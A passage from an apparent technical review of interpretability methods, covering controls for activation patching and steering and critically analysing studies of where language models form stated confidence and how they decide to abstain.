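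In Llama, the translation vector scored 0.82, while four comparison directions of equal length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, where the task was to turn verbs into the past tense, the vector scored 0.54 and a random direction 0.18, but three structured directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. One of these three was the steering vector for a different task. If the random direction had been the only control, the past-tense vector would have looked specific to its task.

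Another way to rule out mere damage is to measure an outcome that damage is very unlikely to produce, such as new answers that still follow the rules of the task. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of that state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the residual stream at one token without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state matched the altered bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits in the same number of dimensions. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction changed to fit the new move.

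### The run's own vector and other donors

Overwriting a vector with itself tests whether the code works, though not what the vector contains. The program stores a vector, runs the same prompt again and writes the vector back at the same layer and position, which should leave the output unchanged apart from rounding. Without this check, a programming error can be mistaken for a finding. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), transplants into the small model StableLM-2 1.6B restored all of the correct behaviour or more at every layer, even the earliest. The paper traces this to a mismatch in how the software indexes that model's layers, which made the program insert vectors from near the end of the network at every layer. Writing those vectors back into the run they came from would probably have changed its output and exposed the error.

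A donor from an unrelated prompt is a fairer control than a random vector because the model produced it in a normal run. The interpretation of the comparison depends on what the two donors have in common. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) transplants the outputs of attention heads between prompts that illustrate a rule with examples. Its control donor has the same rule and number of examples but different tokens, so any effect that remains must come from content that does not depend on the tokens. The paper also patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit, and attributes the effect to the circuit only if the matched donor outperforms both controls.

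In studies of confidence, the donor can come from a different question with the same confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues use such swaps to measure how much a vector from any other question disturbs Gemma's rating. They then count only the additional shift from a donor with a different rating as a transfer of confidence. This rules out the explanation that the new question's content disrupted the model, but the additional shift could still come from properties that correlate with confidence. For example, low-rated questions might concern more obscure topics or have longer answers.

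For wrong answers, the equivalent control is a donor run that also gave a wrong answer. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) transplanted vectors between two wrong runs of the same prompt. This corrected the answer about as rarely as running the prompt again. A donor from a correct run must therefore do more than give the model another attempt.

### Choosing a position to compare

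A position control repeats the intervention at another position in the prompt. It is nearly worthless if no later position attends to the one chosen, because changing the vector there cannot affect the output and any position the model uses will seem important by comparison. A fair control position is about as far from the end of the prompt as the original, can attend to the same earlier text, and receives a similar amount of attention from later tokens.

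An adjacent token meets most of these conditions. In Gemma, the token after the post-answer newline can attend to the whole question and answer, yet restoring its vector brought back almost none of the lost confidence. This rules out the possibility that restoring any vector just after the answer would work. Later tokens may still attend more to the newline than to its neighbour, which would make any disturbance at the newline have a larger effect. The same-confidence donors control for this because they disturb the newline itself.

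Intervening at other positions can have as large an effect as intervening at the position of interest. In the fully trained Pythia 160M, a random vector lowered the logit difference by 4.13 at the second "John" and by 4.45 at a control position, the token right after the first "John". The size of the effect therefore did not distinguish the second "John", but its change of sign during training did. Disturbing that position helped the model early in training and harmed it later, while the effect at the three other positions that Dahiya and Blondin tested had the same sign at both stages.

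*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) compares prompts that differ in their instruction and, as a control, patches tokens that are identical in both. These tokens match the instruction tokens in position and number, so if patching them changed the answer, that would point to an effect of position or activation size. However, if the identical tokens come after the instruction, their vectors may already contain information about it through attention. Researchers can also shuffle positions, writing each donor vector to a position it did not come from. The vectors are still natural but no longer fit the text around them.

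Mehrafarin and colleagues patched only the last position of the recipient prompt. They chose it after a trial on 64 problems, using a score based on the probability p of the model's original answer and its probability p̃ after the patch:

patch effect = (p − p̃) / p̃

A fall in the probability of the original answer from 0.90 to 0.05 scores 17. The last position had the highest scores. Damage also lowers this probability, so the measure identifies the position most sensitive to change, whatever the cause.

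### Staying within the natural range

An intervention can also succeed by creating a vector that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example with vectors of four numbers, which three units read. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The network chooses class A if the outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. The third unit computes

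x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

Class A consists of the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs zero for all four. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero, so the network switches to class A through a unit that plays no part in classifying real members of A. A researcher who saw only the switch would conclude that the steering direction had reproduced the way the network normally classifies inputs as A.

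Such a change may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with an input from the surrounding context and a third class, C. The circuit assigns the steered vector to class A when this input is below 0.75 and to class C when it is above 0.75, but it assigns unsteered vectors to class C only when the input is above 1. They therefore recommend testing an intervention in several contexts. Some departures from the natural range are harmless, for instance when the vector has moved in a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero.

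Researchers check whether patched vectors are unusual by comparing them with many natural ones. Grant and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points in one cloud must move to form the other. Their baseline is the distance between two samples of natural vectors, and all three types of intervention they tested, including adding a mean difference, exceeded it. Kumaran and colleagues report that the shifts in their Gemma experiments stayed within the range of natural differences between trials, and were similar at the newline and at the neighbouring control position. This makes a crude disturbance unlikely, but a vector can be a normal distance from the others and still lie where no natural vector does. A complete vector from another run is natural by itself, though it may never have occurred with the recipient's text.

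The length of a steering vector can also be compared with how much the residual stream vector changes naturally between two conditions. In the study by Shih and colleagues, the steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural length, they had almost no effect, with scores of 0.007 and 0.017. Transplanting the correct prompt's vector at that one layer had just as little effect. The steering vectors changed the answer without recreating the model's normal state at that layer.

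Cosine similarity is often a poor test of whether a vector is natural, because residual stream vectors tend to share a large common component, which keeps the angle between them small when measured from zero. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a language model's last-token vectors for 169 demographic profiles. At layer 17, the median cosine similarity between two profiles was 0.90, and the lowest was 0.73. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in the last layer of GPT-2, the average vectors for different tokens are typically only 0.3 times as far from their common centre as that centre is from zero.

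For example, let the high-confidence vector be (10, 1) and the low-confidence vector be (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although they represent opposite levels of confidence. A patched vector of (10, 5) has a similarity of 0.93 to the high-confidence vector, but it lies five times as far from the mean, (10, 0), as either natural vector. Subtracting the mean turns the natural vectors into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1, and the patched vector into (0, 5). The similarity between (0, 5) and (0, 1) is 1, so the check must also compare their lengths.

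*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) recommends this kind of centring for the same reason, but centring does not improve every comparison. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, centring raised the correlation between the model's vectors and survey data from 0.19 to 0.30 across all profiles, but lowered it among profiles of the same type.

### What each control excludes

| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves |
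|---|---|---|
| The run's own vector | The code writes to the wrong place | Any real change to the vector has this effect |
| Random vector of equal length | Any vector of this size would do | The random vector did more damage than the donor's |
| Random direction added in steering | Any push of this size would do | Many structured directions work equally well |
| Steering direction for another task | Any structured direction would do | The push is far larger than natural changes |
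| Unrelated position | A change anywhere in the prompt would do | The control position has no route to the output |
| Neighbouring position | Any token near this one would do | Later tokens attend more to the chosen position |
| Shuffled positions | Natural vectors in any arrangement would do | The vectors carry only what suits that type of token |
| Donor from an unrelated prompt | Any natural vector would do | The matched donor passes on a format or topic |
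| Donor with the same confidence | Another question's content upsets the rating | Something that goes along with confidence has the effect |
| Donor that also gave a wrong answer | Any change of state gives a second chance | An unidentified feature of correct runs has the effect |
| Comparison with natural vectors | The vector is far outside the usual range | The vector does not fit the recipient's text |

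## Where stated confidence is formed and how it reaches the report

When Gemma 3 27B rates one of its answers "Almost certain", it may have computed that rating only after the prompt asked for one, or it may have evaluated the answer while processing it and stored the result. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed experiments to distinguish these possibilities and presented them at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

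### Two accounts of when the rating forms

On the just-in-time account, Gemma computes its confidence only at the report position, using information from the question and the answer. On the stored-confidence account, which the researchers call cached retrieval, Gemma computes its confidence as it processes the answer and stores it in the vector at the post-answer position. Later positions retrieve it from there.

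Under both accounts, an intervention at the report position can change the rating, but the accounts make different predictions about the newline after the answer. If Gemma computes confidence just in time, the newline's vector may contain plenty of information about the answer, but pushing it towards "high confidence" should not change the rating. If Gemma stores confidence at the newline, the push should change the rating, and do so at lower layers than the same push at the report position.

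The newline's vector might hold information relevant to confidence, such as how familiar the topic is, and later positions might turn this into a rating only when the model is asked for one. This is hard to distinguish from the vector storing a finished judgement, because steering or swapping the vector would change the rating in either case.

Gemma first answered questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in a prompt that began with the confidence instructions. The researchers intervened only in the second prompt, where the instructions follow the answer and so cannot affect the newline's vector. However, this prompt opens by telling Gemma that it will see a question and an answer it gave before, which may prompt it to assess that answer. The experiments can therefore show that confidence information forms before the request for a rating, but not that it forms whenever Gemma answers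 a question in ordinary use.

### Steering, restoring and erasing one position

Kumaran and colleagues steered 200 trials at each layer and position. Because Gemma tends to give high ratings, they drew half of the trials from the top three ratings and half from the bottom three, which gave an average confidence of 0.55 before steering. The high- and low-confidence directions moved the rating most at layers 21 to 25 when applied at the newline, and at layers 30 to 35 when applied at the report position. The newline peak is in the earlier layers, as it must be if the stored-confidence account is correct. The researchers tested every layer from 20 to 35 but only six others (0, 10, 15, 40, 50 and 61), so they could have missed a peak just outside that range.

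They also steered at the answer itself, which had an effect at the last answer token but not at the first. They left the last answer token out of their later tests because its vector is part of the answer, so changing it might change which answer Gemma is rating. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves open the possibility that the confidence already exists at the last answer token and the newline only copies it.

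The researchers checked whether the steering direction might represent cautious wording rather than confidence. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the answers, most of which were only a few tokens long, and found no hedging words such as "maybe" or "perhaps".

A more serious worry is that steering at strength 5, the stronger setting, pushed the vectors out of their natural range. Kumaran and colleagues compared vectors from pairs of trials at layer 25. Their table shows that, at the newline, the middle 90% of pairs had cosine similarities between 0.998 (an angle of about 3.6°) and 1.000. Steering at strength 5 left the vector with a similarity to its original of 0.992 (about 7.3°) in the high-confidence direction and 0.994 in the low-confidence direction. These figures contradict the paper's statement that all the shifts stayed well within the natural range, although the vectors' lengths did stay within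 it.

The steering result holds despite this error. At strength 2, the similarity at the newline was 0.999, within the range, and the ratings still changed. At the neighbouring control position, steering at strength 5 also took the vectors out of range, with similarities of 0.993 and 0.995, but did not affect the rating. The size of the effect at strength 5 is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from a vector that Gemma would rarely produce.

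In the restoration test on 200 highly rated answers, recovery at layer 25 was 24.3% at the newline and −1.4% at the neighbouring position. Recovery at the report position rose sharply only after layer 30.

A vector that stores confidence might restore only a quarter of it for several reasons. Tokens after the newline had already attended to its corrupted version in the first 25 layers. From layer 26 on, attention could mix information from the garbled answer back into the newline, and every later token could still attend to the garbled answer directly. "No chance" is also a reasonable rating for an unreadable answer, so Gemma had good evidence for low confidence even with the vector restored. The 24.3% therefore doesn't measure how much of Gemma's confidence the newline normally carries. However, the rest may reach the report by other routes, and restoring one position at one layer cannot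 distinguish between these explanations.

Mean ablation, which erases the information specific to a trial, gave the same ordering with 400 trials at each layer and position. It disrupted the rating most at layer 25 for the newline and after layer 30 for the report position, and had no effect at the neighbouring position. The disruption was again partial, perhaps because later layers can restore the information from the answer tokens or because it had already reached other positions.

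### Swapping confidence between questions

The newline's vector could matter because it describes the answer, with no confidence in it at all. To test this, the researchers transplanted newline vectors between questions in a two-by-two design:

| | Donor with a high rating | Donor with a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient with a high rating | Disturbance only | Disturbance, plus a fall if the vector carries confidence |
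| Recipient with a low rating | Disturbance, plus a rise if the vector carries confidence | Disturbance only |

Each row used the same 400 recipients in both columns, so only the donor changes within a row. Gemma had given just 221 low ratings, so the researchers drew the 400 low-rated recipients with replacement. The bottom row therefore contains less independent evidence than 400 distinct recipients would provide. The researchers also matched donors to recipients by length. On average, the questions differed by at most 2.7 tokens and the answers by at most 0.5.

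Low-rated donors lowered the ratings of high-rated recipients, and high-rated donors raised the ratings of low-rated recipients. Both changes were larger than those from same-confidence donors. The effect peaked at layer 26 and appeared in the average confidence, the logit difference and the share of changed ratings. Swaps at the report position also transferred confidence, but at later layers. Swaps at the neighbouring position did not transfer confidence.

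The swap is the strongest evidence that the newline's vector carries something general about confidence, because the recipient's own question and answer stay in the text throughout. Matching for length rules out the possibility that the effect arises because low-rated answers are longer. The swap did not match donors by correctness, so high-rated donors were more often right. The steering test helps here because its direction came only from correct answers. Neither test separates confidence from familiarity with the topic.

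### The route from the answer to the report

Attention blocking can show which positions pass the information on. Kumaran and colleagues used it with two prompts. The long prompt is the main one, with its ten confidence phrases. The short prompt has a single line after the newline, which asks for a digit from 0 to 9. They ran 500 trials on the short prompt, using the 12-layer windows described earlier.

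| Prompt | Connection cut | Outputs that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Report position to the newline | 21% |
| Short | Report position to the neighbouring control position | About 10% |
| Short | Report position to the question and answer | About 10% |
| Short | Newline to the last answer token, or to the whole answer | About 20% |
| Long | Report position to the question, the answer or both | About 10% |
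| Long | Report position to the newline | No more than the control |
| Long | All later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, but the newline can still read that token | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| Long | The same, but the newline can still read the answer | 40% |

In the short prompt, the results indicate a route from the answer to the newline and then to the report position. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer had the most effect when the window of blocked layers was centred on layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the report position to the newline had the most effect when the window was centred on layers 30 to 36. These depths are approximate because the windows are wide. A window centred on layer 28 covers about layers 22 to 34, and one centred on layer 30 covers about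 layers 24 to 36. The order still agrees with the steering and swap results.

The direct link between the newline and the report position has a modest effect. Cutting it changed the reported digit about 11 percentage points more often than cutting an irrelevant connection, which changed about one digit in ten. The changes may also be small, such as 8 becoming 7, although the logit difference fell as well.

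In the long prompt, cutting the direct link had no effect, but stopping all later tokens from reading the newline changed 20% of the ratings. The researchers propose that the instruction tokens in between relay the newline's contents.

This explanation also weakens their argument that the small effect of cutting the report position off from the question and answer rules out just-in-time computation. If the instruction tokens can relay information from the newline, they can also attend to the answer directly, combine it with the request for a rating and pass on the result. Confidence would then still be computed on request, but across the instruction tokens instead of mainly at the last token. Even the short prompt has a few tokens that could do this, including the words "State Confidence". The blocking tests show that the report position does not assess the answer by attending to it directly,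 but they do not rule out that other tokens after the request do so.

The tests that preserve a single pathway are more informative about this. When no later token could read the last answer token, 50% of the ratings changed, compared with 20% when only the newline could read it. For the whole answer, the figures were 70% and 40%. Preserving the newline's access therefore prevented 30 percentage points of change in both cases, which is more than half the effect for the last token but less than half for the whole answer. The newline clearly passes on information from the answer that later tokens use. But even allowing for about 10% from the disturbance itself, the 40% that still changed implies that a good deal of information must normally bypass the newline.

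The gap between 20% for cutting off the newline and 70% for cutting off the answer supports the same conclusion, though it exaggerates the difference. Gemma can still use the answer when the newline is cut off, but when the answer is cut off, it can use only what other tokens have already stored. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway but not the only one. Their figures support that for the last answer token, but for the whole answer they are consistent with cached retrieval being one major pathway among several.

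### What the stored vector contains

The obvious candidate for the stored information is the probability Gemma gave to its own answer. In first-order accounts of confidence from neuroscience, confidence comes from the same signal that drives the decision. In second-order accounts, a separate evaluation of the decision contributes to confidence, which would let a system notice its own errors.

To test the first-order account, the researchers intervened at the colon directly before the answer. The final vector at this colon determines the probabilities for the first answer token. Steering, restoring or erasing the vectors there changed the confidence rating about as little as interventions at the neighbouring control position. A linear probe on the vectors at the colon explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the newline.

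The null result does not rule out that the newline holds a summary of how probable the whole answer was. Gemma computes the colon's vector before the answer appears, so this vector cannot contain an assessment of that answer. It also determines the probability of only the first answer token, while the vectors at the answer tokens determine the probabilities of the rest.

A comparison with the answer's actual log-probabilities tests this more directly. For each answer, the researchers took the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the token log-probabilities, as well as the values for the first and last tokens. The single best predictor of stated confidence was the minimum, which explained 10.1% of the variance. All six together explained 10.0%, since they largely repeat each other and the researchers scored every regression on trials it had not been fitted to. They then added the newline's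 vector to the regression and measured the gain:

R²(unique) = R²(vector and log-probabilities) − R²(log-probabilities)

At layer 40, the gain was 0.38, for a total of about 0.48. That is well below the other probe's 0.75, perhaps because the two analyses set the strength of the regression penalty differently. If so, 0.38 is probably an underestimate.

This makes it very unlikely that stated confidence is only a readout of log-probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the rest is an evaluation of the answer, but the regression does not establish this. It compares six numbers with a vector of several thousand, which also contains information about the topic and the type of question. If Gemma tends to report high confidence on geography questions, for instance, the vector would predict some of the variance through the topic alone. In addition, the gain peaks at layer 40, while interventions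 at the newline worked best at layers 21 to 26, so information that a probe reads at layer 40 may no longer reach the report.

The additional information does not make the rating more accurate either. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability. The rating is still fairly stable. Ratings of the same answers from the two prompts, with the instructions before or after the answer, correlated at 0.63, so one explains about 40% of the variance in the other. Something other than the log-probabilities makes Gemma's ratings consistent.

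Work on other models gives some idea of what that might be. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one direction in the residual stream that tracks accuracy and another, nearly at right angles to it, that tracks stated confidence. The accuracy direction separated right from wrong answers by almost two standard deviations, even when the prompt never mentioned confidence. Steering along the stated-confidence direction changed the confidence the model reported. A model can therefore have good information about its accuracy that its stated confidence barely reflects. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right.

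Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied confidently wrong answers in two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The model first answers a question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answer in the text with a different one and measured the effect on

mean logit of six high ratings (70 to 99) − mean logit of six low ratings (0 to 30)

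For example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. These were the four kinds of replacement in Qwen, with the average change in the score:

| Replacement answer | Example | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the correct answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
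| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements lowered confidence by similar amounts, and "board game" lowered it about as much as the correct answer did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence is tied to the answer it committed to, whether or not that answer is correct.

The conclusion holds for questions the researchers selected because inserting the correct answer sharply lowered the models' confidence. On other questions, inserting the correct answer raised confidence. The researchers analysed these separately and found a different set of important components, with no overlap among the top ten.

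The same study also provides evidence about the last stage of the route. Zhao and colleagues used gradients to estimate which attention heads and feed-forward blocks contribute most to high ratings, then tested the top ten by replacing each one's output at the report position with its output from the run with the correct answer. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, nearly all of the important components were feed-forward blocks in layers 24 to 35. In Llama, which has 28 layers, the heads and blocks that passed the replacement test were in layers 13 to 27. These results are compatible with storage after the answer, since later components still have to turn the information gathered at the report position into a rating. They are not independent evidence for storage, because the replacements changed only the report position.

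Evidence that some models largely ignore their answers when stating confidence also complicates the idea that a model assesses its answer and stores the result. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) identifies the failure to base confidence on the model's own answer as a main cause of overconfidence. In Gemma, by contrast, 70% of the ratings changed when later tokens had no access to the answer. These findings may be compatible, because a model that rates every plausible answer to a given question equally would still need an answer to rate. A better test would replace Gemma's answers with other plausible ones and check whether the newline's vector changes along the confidence direction.

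Kumaran and colleagues also did not block the newline's access to the question. Blocking its access to the answer changed only about 20% of the outputs, so part of what it stores could be an estimate of how hard the question is.

### Other prompts, datasets and models

The main results held when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100 instead of a phrase. They also held on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems of which Gemma solved only 40.2%, so the results are less likely to depend on recalling trivia. The swap was less convincing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Gemma gave mostly high ratings there, and most of the effect came from swapping high-rated donors into low-rated recipients. The caption describes this effect as a non-significant trend, which does not fit well with the paper's general statement that the pattern held on all datasets.

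In Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers, interventions at the newline again had an effect, but those at the neighbouring position did not. The report position became important at later layers. Steering was weaker than in Gemma. One likely reason is that Qwen rarely used the extreme ratings, so the researchers had to build the direction from answers rated "Likely" (0.6 to 0.7) and "Unlikely" (0.3 to 0.4), rather than "Almost certain" and "No chance" as in Gemma.

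All these experiments used fixed prompt wording. Kumaran and colleagues note that they did not try small paraphrases or instructions such as one to respond "confidently", and that they have not identified the attention heads that fetch the stored information. Testing an instruction to sound confident would be useful because it could show whether the instruction changes the newline's vector or only how the report position turns that vector into words.

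### Models that reason before they answer

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, writes out its reasoning, which gives it many more places to store confidence. On TriviaQA, it rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so the researchers selected trials from the extremes of its ratings. For the restoration test, they garbled the question, reasoning and answer together, and the test worked at the newline, as it had in Gemma. Swapping newline vectors also transferred confidence, mainly from high-rated donors to low-rated recipients.

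Erasing the vector at the report position disrupted the rating, but erasing the one at the newline disrupted it no more than erasing its neighbour's did. Probes predicted the eventual rating more accurately as the reasoning went on, and at its last token they did about as well as at the newline. These results fit the claim that confidence forms before the request, but not the claim that it is held in a single store after the answer. The reasoning tokens may provide a backup, but this remains a conjecture until someone erases their vectors and the newline's together.

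Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, obtained a similar result in a model they had trained to state its confidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason, answer and then give a confidence p between 0 and 1, with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

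The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.9 gives 0.27. Training cut the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Guo and colleagues then patched vectors in the trained model. Patching at the position of the confidence digit had almost no effect, while patching at random positions in the reasoning had a considerably larger one. They conclude that the model forms its confidence during the reasoning and only states it at the digit. They call the evidence suggestive because each patch changed the vector of just one token.

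This result may not conflict with the Gemma results, where the report position had a strong effect, because that position comes before the rating. If Guo and colleagues patched the vector of the digit itself, the model had already chosen the digit, so the patch could hardly have changed it. The larger effect in the reasoning could also be due to general damage, which would be expected to have a large effect at any position that many later tokens attend to. A comparison with patches from donors of the same confidence, as in the Gemma swaps, would show whether those positions carry confidence in particular.

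Another measurement fits the idea that the information exists before the model learns to report it well. They compared the trained and untrained models' vectors at the confidence digit using centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged, with 1 meaning identically. The similarity stayed close to 1 at every layer, and training changed the model's predictions mainly at the digit. Training thus seems to have adjusted how the model converts existing information into a number. However, a measure of the overall arrangement can miss a change along one small direction, and confidence may well occupy one.

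Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are a harder case for the stored-confidence account. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL, which describes an image, reasons about it, answers and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. They also tested VL-Calibration, a version of the model trained further to make its confidence match its accuracy. They used attention masking to hide 25%, 50%, 75% or all of what the model had written before its rating. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75% of this text, then rose again when they hid all of it. If the rating depended on the text, confidence should have kept falling.

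Their summary score is the average confidence with the text visible minus the average with all of it hidden, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| VL-Calibration | −0.012 | −0.018 |

In the calibrated models, hiding the text slightly raised the rating on average, although these models had far lower calibration errors than the originals. Yang and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely independent of what the model wrote. Since the image and the question stay visible, the models may base their ratings mainly on how hard the question looks.

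The averages overstate this independence, because a rise on one question can cancel a fall on another. Gemma's 70% is a share of changed ratings, so the two experiments measure different things. In a separate test that avoids the cancelling, Yang and colleagues replaced one part of the text with an alternative and measured how far the distribution over the possible ratings moved, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). In the smaller Qwen3-VL, replacing the answer moved the distribution by no more than 0.1 in 58 to 72% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the reasoning moved it that little in only 18 to 23%, so the reasoning affected the rating in most cases, though not necessarily in the right direction. In VL-Calibration, the shares with little change were higher, at 78 to 89% for the answer and 34 to 48% for the reasoning.

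The models' own expressions of doubt also had little consistent effect on their confidence ratings. Yang and colleagues cut off the reasoning just before words such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and again at the end of the sentence containing them, and asked for a rating each time. In Qwen3-VL, the two ratings differed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. In VL-Calibration, this share was 49%, but the larger changes were not consistently downwards.

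## Decisions to commit, abstain or answer yes or no

Whether a model gives its answer or withholds it depends on both its level of confidence and the rule it applies to that level, so a confidence rating alone does not determine the decision. The simplest rule is to answer when confidence is above a threshold and abstain when it is below. If an intervention makes a model abstain more often, it may have lowered the confidence or raised the threshold, and we cannot determine which from the abstention rate alone.

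### Four phases of the abstention experiment

In the study where GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues ran the same multiple-choice questions in several phases:

| Phase | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four answers, with no option to decline | Measure confidence before abstaining is possible |
| 2 | Choose one of the four answers or a fifth option, abstaining | Check whether Phase 1 confidence predicts abstention |
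| 3 | As in Phase 2, while the researchers steer Gemma 3 27B | Change the confidence |
| 4 | Abstain if confidence is below a stated threshold | Change the rule |

GPT-4o's log-probability confidence in Phase 1 predicted abstention in Phase 2, with a standardised effect about ten times as large as those of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. Phase 1 had no option to abstain, so that option cannot have influenced the confidence. However, confidence alone did not account for most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions. Its pseudo-R² was only 0.11, on a scale from 0 (no better than predicting the same rate for every question) to 1 (perfect prediction).

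Models given the same prompt also had very different confidence thresholds for answering. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain at 77% confidence, while for Gemma 3 27B the threshold was 38%.

Phase 4 varied the stated threshold from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, though it did not follow the instruction literally. Leaving out a small term for difficulty, the fitted threshold at which it abstained half the time was

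T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in per cent. At 80% confidence, T is about 46%. When the prompt told GPT-4o to answer if it was more than 46% confident, it still declined half of the questions on which its confidence was 80%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

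Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the stated threshold changes the decision rule but leaves the underlying confidence essentially unchanged. Their main evidence is that Phase 1 confidence still predicts abstention at every threshold. But Phase 1 confidence comes from a run with no stated threshold, so the threshold instruction could not have altered it. When they measured confidence during Phase 4, it already reflected the instruction.

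### Steering the decision

For Phase 3, the researchers built a steering vector from Gemma's Phase 2 runs. They ranked trials by a margin:

margin = highest confidence in a real answer − confidence in abstaining

As with the confidence ratings, they took the mean vector of 25 large-margin trials and subtracted the mean vector of 25 small-margin trials, using only trials with correct answers. They then added the difference, or its negative, to the residual stream at the last prompt token on 500 other questions. At the strongest setting, the added vector was 6% as long as the residual stream vector.

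Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma answered far fewer questions when steered towards low confidence, but the answers it gave were only slightly more accurate, with 59.2% correct compared with 53.7% when steered towards high confidence.

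Opposite pushes have opposite effects, which general damage to the model would not easily explain. Another possible explanation is that the vector acts directly on the abstention option. Average confidence in abstaining was 0.12 in the large-margin trials and 0.27 in the small-margin trials, so the two groups also differ in their tendency to produce "5", the digit for abstaining. A vector that only made this digit less likely would also have reduced abstention. The paper's main text compares steering with an unsteered baseline, but not with a random direction or one built for another task.

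### What the mediation analysis measures

Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out how steering changed the decision, with two intermediate quantities, or mediators. The first, M₁, is the change in the margin. They describe it as a redistribution of confidence from abstaining to the real answers.

The second mediator, M₂, represents a change in policy. The researchers fitted two curves that predict abstention from the highest real-answer confidence, one for runs without steering and one for steered runs. M₂ is the steered curve minus the unsteered curve at the confidence observed in a given trial, so it is negative if Gemma abstains less often at the same confidence when steered.

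With X for the signed steering strength, and omitting constants and error terms, the model is

M₁ = a₁X

M₂ = a₂X

log(p / (1 − p)) = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

where p is the probability of abstaining. The effect through the margin is a₁b₁, the effect through policy is a₂b₂, and c′ is whatever neither mediator captures. A separate regression on X alone gives the total effect, c.

| Route | Estimated effect | Share of the total effect |
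|---|---|---|
| Redistributed confidence | −0.55 | 67% |
| Changed policy | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither mediator | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total, from the separate regression | −0.82 | 100% |

The three shares add up to 132%, so they aren't parts of a single total. The logistic model is non-linear, and adding predictors changes the scale of its coefficients. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this and treat only the shares' relative sizes as meaningful.

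A bigger problem is that the first mediator, M₁, is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma outputs its most likely option, so it abstains whenever the margin is negative. Suppose its confidences equal the unsteered averages, 0.37 in the best real answer and 0.25 in abstaining, so the margin is 0.12. If steering lowers the margin by 0.20, to −0.08, Gemma abstains. The starting margin and M₁ together completely determine the decision, so M₁ was bound to account for much of the effect.

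Whether steering has changed a model's confidence or its policy also depends partly on how the terms are defined. Suppose steering makes abstaining more likely but leaves the probability of the best real answer unchanged. This counts as redistributed confidence, because the margin between the two falls, and also as a changed policy, because the model is more likely to abstain at the same real-answer confidence.

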